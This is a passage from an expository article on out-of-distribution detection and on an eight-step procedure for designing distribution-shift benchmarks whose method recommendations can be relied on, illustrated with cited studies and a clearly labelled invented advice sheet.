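With 100 examples, a share of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is too large for the group to tell whether Energy or Mahalanobis distance is better on kidney slides. MCM is clearly much worse there, and Energy is clearly much worse on blurred scans. Mahalanobis distance is the safest of the three because none of its results is very bad. Before using it, the group should also check how many usable slides from an unfamiliar hospital it rejects.

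The remedies differ mainly in the data they need.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist from neural collapse | The trained model, its training data and past results on similar models | Transformers and ImageNet models |
| Lowest percentile | Unlabelled ID images | When a signal is uninformative, or an OOD input looks familiar on every signal |
| Calibrated weights (SABRE) | A small labelled sample of ID and OOD inputs, and several detectors | When no detector works, or future OOD inputs differ from the sample |
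| Revalidation | A labelled sample for each new domain or model | When future OOD inputs differ from the sample |

If the group can collect even 50 likely OOD inputs, it should test several detectors on them. This would reveal the worst failures, such as MCM's on tissue. The lowest-percentile method is more useful when nobody can supply OOD examples, but the group can also include it in the test.

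### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing a better detector can't solve the underlying problem. We want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but logit-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether the input's features are unusual. A classifier trained only on known classes need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. If it separates cats from dogs by ear shape, it may confidently label an aeroplane with similar shapes as a cat or a dog.

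They support this with several experiments:

- A network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When Li and colleagues used dogs as the OOD class, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.
- They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. On difficult OOD data, even this "oracle" could not separate the two completely.
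- Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD data, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.
- Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. The model is rightly unsure which label to give them, so logit-based scores confuse them with OOD images.

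A nonlinear detector might find differences in the features that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible. The experiments do show that much of the useful information is hard to find without OOD examples, which is a good reason to collect some.

Among the usual fixes they examine, combining feature and logit scores helps on some datasets but not consistently, which fits the mixed results of the lowest-percentile method. Training a model to be unsure about a set of OOD images improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. The hospital group would get better warnings but fewer correct answers at the fifth hospital. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later.

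Part of the measured failure comes from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the training data. Fixing this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper also found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle with access to OOD data, which supports the objection.

Users often need to know whether to trust the model's answer, rather than which distribution an input came from, and a detector can help with that even if it is imperfect at telling ID from OOD inputs. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, found that detectors separate ID from OOD data better in the settings where the model's errors grow more. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes metrics that jointly test how well a detector flags OOD inputs and the model's own mistakes.

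This reply justifies using a detector that has proved useful on known kinds of failure. It doesn't help with the aeroplane that the cat–dog classifier confidently labels a dog, because the label is wrong and the score doesn't show it. In three of the five tasks in *MOOD*, even a classifier trained to separate ID from OOD features did no better than chance, so changing the detector would not help there. Li and colleagues suggest extensive pretraining on many classes, which generally improves detection, but the largest model they tested still had an error of over 5% that they attribute to indistinguishable features.

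## Designing a benchmark whose advice can be relied on

Many people can't test methods on their own data, so they depend on what a benchmark's designers recommend. The eight steps below are meant to make those recommendations more reliable.

### 1. Name the decision and the user

A designer should first write down who will use the results, which methods they will choose between, and what they will know when they choose. For example, if users won't have labels from a new hospital, the benchmark shouldn't use such labels for tuning.

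*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) ties each of its seven datasets to a decision, such as whether to rely on a model of a power plant's output during a heatwave, or whether to keep a cheap air-quality sensor in service through its first winter. It compares 12 methods for predicting a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Each method is tuned without any data from the new conditions, as an engineer would have to tune it.

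If nobody can say what a user would do differently when two methods swap places, the benchmark doesn't yet serve a clear decision.

### 2. Describe each shift in measurable terms

A name such as "new region" describes where the data come from but not what has changed. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, from relation shift, a change in the probability of each label for the same input.

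A change in the mix of people and a change in how their features relate to the outcome call for different remedies. Suppose that among people of a certain age, education and occupation, 70% earn over $50,000 in one place and 30% in another. The best prediction for them is "yes" in the first place and "no" in the second, so no model that uses only these three features can be best in both. Reweighting the training examples won't solve this, but a new feature or labels from the second place might. If only the mix of people differed, one good model could serve both places, and reweighting could help.

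To measure each kind, Liu and colleagues compare accuracy on inputs that are common in both places. They weight each input *x* by

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)),

where *p* and *q* are the input densities in training and in use. Suppose a model is 85% accurate in the first place and 74% in the second. On the shared inputs, it is 84% accurate with outcomes from the first place and 76% with outcomes from the second. The relation shift then accounts for 8 of the 11 points lost, and the input shift for the other 3.

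The WhyShift benchmark uses census and traffic records. In 169 pairs of training and test populations, accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A change in the relation between features and labels caused over half of the drop in 87% of these pairs. This share may be lower for images, because an image usually contains most of the information needed to label it, while tables often lack important features.

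When Liu and colleagues applied an income model trained on Californians to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points. Adding a feature for English proficiency reduced the drop to 2.1 points, but the same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota. Puerto Rico and South Dakota are both "new regions", so that description is too coarse to guide the choice of remedy.

### 3. Vary the kind and size of shift under control

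A benchmark that tests only one size of shift can't show at what size the ranking of methods changes. *TabFSBench* (2025) tests models on tables with increasing degrees of feature shift. Language models adapted to tables were notably robust, but no better than other models when the shift was small.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) controls the shift by redrawing photographs in different visual styles. It applies 20 styles to 12 image datasets with 20 classes each, which gives 4,800 groups. A designer picks *K* classes and *K* styles. Each class keeps all its training images in one style and a fraction μ of those in each other style, while the test images are balanced.

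They compared seven methods on eight of the datasets. When μ was small, methods that use group labels generally did better, especially undersampling. As μ rose, the methods performed more similarly and their ranking changed. The ranking also changed with *K*. At *K* = 12, none of the methods that train without group labels significantly beat ERM on any dataset.

Mussard and colleagues suggest that more diverse data make models rely less on style. But raising *K* also weakened the spurious correlation, because the share of a class's training images in its main style is

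1 / (1 + (*K* − 1)μ).

With μ = 0.1, this share falls from 91% for *K* = 2 to 48% for *K* = 12, which could also explain why ERM caught up. Keeping it at 91% with 12 styles would require a μ of about 0.009, but the smallest value they tested was 0.05. They report 840 training runs per dataset, which matches six settings with seven methods and 20 runs each, so they seem to have varied *K* and μ one at a time. We therefore don't know whether undersampling keeps its advantage when there are many styles and μ is very small.

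A control meant to adjust a benchmark's difficulty may also fail to do so. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) selects training rows from a table so that the link between a feature and the label looks stronger, weaker or reversed. Selecting fewer rows or targeting a more important feature made the test harder, as intended, but distorting the link more strongly did not reliably do so. Designers should check that each control changes the difficulty as intended and report any other property that changes with it.

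### 4. Drop datasets that separate nothing

One of the validity tests already checks whether a benchmark separates methods. Removing datasets on which all methods tie saves computation and keeps chance differences out of the ranking, but the removal rule can also produce the result.

*INCONVENIENT* started with 200 datasets. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues discarded any distorted training sample that lowered performance by less than 0.1 (AUROC for classification, R² for regression). They also dropped samples that caused no more damage than others they had already kept. About 15,500 samples remained.

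This rule selects samples that lower performance, whether or not they separate the methods. If every method loses 0.2 on a sample, the sample stays. The finding that every method does worse, by 0.18 to 0.24 AUROC on average, is therefore partly a result of the rule. In a separate analysis of seven classification datasets, which seems to include milder samples, distorting the least important features lowered performance by less than 0.04.

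The published results list different numbers of samples for different methods, which suggests that the filter ran separately for each method. That would penalize robust methods. Suppose method A loses 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 on three samples, and method B loses 0.11, 0.12 and 0.20. A's average loss is 0.09 and B's is 0.14. If the filter removes A's two small losses, A's average rises to 0.20 while B's stays at 0.14, so A looks worse than B.

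A safer way to filter datasets is to compare the differences between methods with the noise between repeated runs, using pilot runs that don't count towards the final results. Designers should fix the cut-off in advance and publish the scores for the datasets they remove, so that readers can check whether restoring them changes the conclusion. The removed datasets can still support the advice that any of the methods will do in such cases.

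### 5. Hold out whole datasets

If training and test examples come from the same datasets, a model can score well by recognizing which dataset an example came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could label any prompt from these 11 datasets correctly just by identifying its source.

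The AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The figure of 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. Their scales may differ, so pooling might explain part of the drop. However, Fomin also found that holding out a whole dataset lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points on each of the six datasets with official test sets. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop either, since the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

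If a method scores much worse on held-out datasets than on the ordinary test, the ordinary test is too optimistic. A small gap is reassuring only if the held-out datasets are really different. Fomin warns that testing on held-out datasets understates the problem when datasets share a methodology.

### 6. Publish more than the average

Designers should publish each method's score, variation between repeats and regret for every setting. They should also report the worst result alongside any average, because averages hid a lot in the detector comparisons.

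Lawal and colleagues' results show why one measure isn't enough. Under mild shift, the share of true values inside the predicted ranges was 5 to 10 points lower in the worst subgroup than on average. One method kept this share close to 95% under severe shift, but only because it made no prediction in 85% of cases. Gaussian processes sometimes captured 100% of true values, but their ranges were twice as wide as the full spread of those values, which made them useless to an engineer.

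A benchmark can also have small standard errors because its tests are similar, which doesn't make its results more likely to hold elsewhere. In a second experiment, Mussard and colleagues adapted models from one style to another and tested 25 pairs of styles per dataset. Their standard errors were 73% smaller than on two older benchmarks, the smaller of which has six pairs. If results had varied as much between pairs as on the older benchmarks, going from six pairs to 25 would have reduced the standard error by only 51%, so the results must also have varied less. The smaller standard errors may therefore partly reflect how similar the pairs are.

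In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) recommend publishing the raw result of every run, so that others can check the scores or compute new ones. They also want designers to report failed runs. If a method fails on the hardest datasets and the average leaves those out, the method looks better than it is.

### 7. State advice as conditions, then test the advice

Advice should state the conditions under which it applies, as in "with few minority examples and a large shift, prefer X", like the decision-tree rules for choosing a training method. Users must be able to check these conditions. Bartoš and colleagues distinguish features that a user can observe, such as the amount of data, from those that usually remain unknown. For the unknown ones, they suggest showing whether a method still does well across the plausible values. A relation shift is often unknown, because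 measuring it requires labels from the new population.

Their prototype benchmark compares methods that correct for journals' preference for publishing significant results. One of them, p-uniform\*, did consistently well on two sets of simulations but behaved erratically on two others, apparently because some simulated datasets had few or no non-significant results. A researcher can count the non-significant results before choosing a method, so their number would make a good condition.

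The designer then needs to test the advice by fixing the rules, applying them to new datasets and comparing the results with those of a simple default. Suppose that following the rules beats the default by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 points on four new datasets. The average gain is 0.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 1.5, so the rules may be no better than the default. Testing several settings from each dataset wouldn't help much, because results from the same dataset are correlated.

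Rules that fit past results can be worse than no rule. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) examines methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a small selection of test items. In all five tests on new kinds of models, such as more recent ones, the methods that had learned from past results did worse than selecting items at random.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support recommending any method. Under severe shift, Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked (*p* = 0.63). With only seven datasets, they could easily have missed a real difference, so the right advice is that the evidence doesn't favour any method, not that all methods are equally good.

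### 8. Date the advice and retest it

Changing the base model can reverse the ranking of two methods. Fomin compared classifiers that use a language model's raw internal activations with classifiers that use features another network extracts from those activations. Raw activations did better with Llama-3.1-8B, but extracted features did better with Gemma-3-27B (76.2% accuracy against 68.3%). Advice should therefore include the base models it was tested on and a date for the next test.

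Some advice holds up when a benchmark is expanded. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the WhyShift paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the benchmark from 22 methods to 45 and from five datasets to eight. They still found that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the settings that define the robust methods.

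Old settings remain useful for testing new models. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested a newer pretrained model on six settings from WhyShift and three datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). A designer could rerun a random sample of settings with each new base model, and repeat the whole benchmark only if the recommended method no longer does well on that sample.

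### An advice sheet for an invented benchmark

Suppose a designer has built ScannerShift, an invented benchmark for people like the hospital group. The designer used eight datasets to form the advice and four others to test it. The sheet might look like this, with invented numbers:

ScannerShift advice, version 1.0, December 1, 2026

- Users: teams that train a tumour classifier on slides from two scanners and will keep using both.
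- Methods: ERM, undersampling, resampling and GroupDRO, all with the same pretrained pathology model and 20 tuning trials.
- Default: resampling.
- What to check: count the slides for each combination of diagnosis and scanner. The smallest count is the smallest group. Then calculate the share of slides that follow the main pattern, such as tumour slides from scanner A and healthy slides from scanner B.

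| Smallest group | Share following the pattern | Choose | Gain over ERM (95% interval) | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Below 0.6 | ERM | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 or more | 0.6 to 0.95 | GroupDRO | 9 (5 to 13) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 to 99 | Up to 0.95 | Resampling | 10 (4 to 16) | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Fewer than 20 | Any | No recommendation | – | – | – |

- Scores: points of worst-group accuracy on the four test datasets.
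- Reason for no recommendation: with fewer than 20 slides in the smallest group, repeating the tests changed the winner on five of the eight original datasets. Label more slides before comparing methods.
- Not tested: new scanners, shares above 0.95 and other pretrained models.
- Test of the advice: average regret was 0.8 points for following the table, 1.4 for always using resampling and 7.2 for always using ERM. The table's advantage over resampling is uncertain (−0.3 to 1.5 points).
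- Next test: June 1, 2027, or when a new pathology model comes into wide use.

The hospital group in the earlier example has 40 slides in its smallest group and a share of 0.9, so the sheet points to resampling. A team that doesn't want to count its slides can also use resampling, since choosing a method by the table hasn't clearly given better results.

### What the procedure costs

Testing many settings takes a lot of computation. Mussard and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU hours to compare seven methods. Adding one method to *INCONVENIENT*, with 20 tuning trials for each of 15,500 samples, would take over 300,000 training runs. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues left out several kinds of neural network partly because of the computation required. Bartoš and colleagues suggest publishing the data and all earlier results, so that anyone testing a new method has to run only that method. Designers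 can also drop clearly poor methods after a small first round. If they still have to cut something, testing fewer settings on more datasets will usually give better evidence about whether the advice carries over.

Advice can also become too complicated to use. Three conditions with three levels each produce 27 combinations, and few of them will have enough data. Designers can merge two combinations if recommending the same method for both lowers scores by less than about a point. A default recommendation at the top helps people who can't check the conditions.

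Publishing the conditions also lets developers tune their methods to them, for example to do well at exactly μ = 0.1 if a benchmark always uses that value. To prevent this, designers can publish only the range and draw new values for each release. *Stylized Meta-Album* has enough classes and styles to make new combinations easy, but a method could still exploit the visual artefacts that the style transfer in that dataset sometimes leaves, so it helps to keep at least one real dataset private. Designers who also develop methods have a similar conflict of interest, so Bartoš and colleagues want to separate the two roles.

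### The case for a single headline score

A single score is easy to understand and makes it clear whether a new method beats the old ones. Bartoš and colleagues credit standardized competitions with encouraging major advances, such as ImageNet, which led to the image classifier AlexNet, and CASP, which led to the protein-structure model AlphaFold. A fixed score also limits selective reporting. If a benchmark has 30 settings and no official summary, the developers of almost any method can find a few settings where their method wins.

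These are good reasons to have an official score, but they apply mainly to measuring progress on one agreed task. They apply less to choosing a method for a new dataset, since WhyShift's rankings changed from one shift to another. Bartoš and colleagues argue that a benchmark should rule out clearly poor methods and help people choose among the rest, instead of naming a single winner.

A benchmark can offer both a fixed target for developers and an advice sheet where users can look up their own conditions. To set the target, the designer can choose the headline score before seeing any results, ideally average regret on held-out datasets, and report the largest regret beside it.
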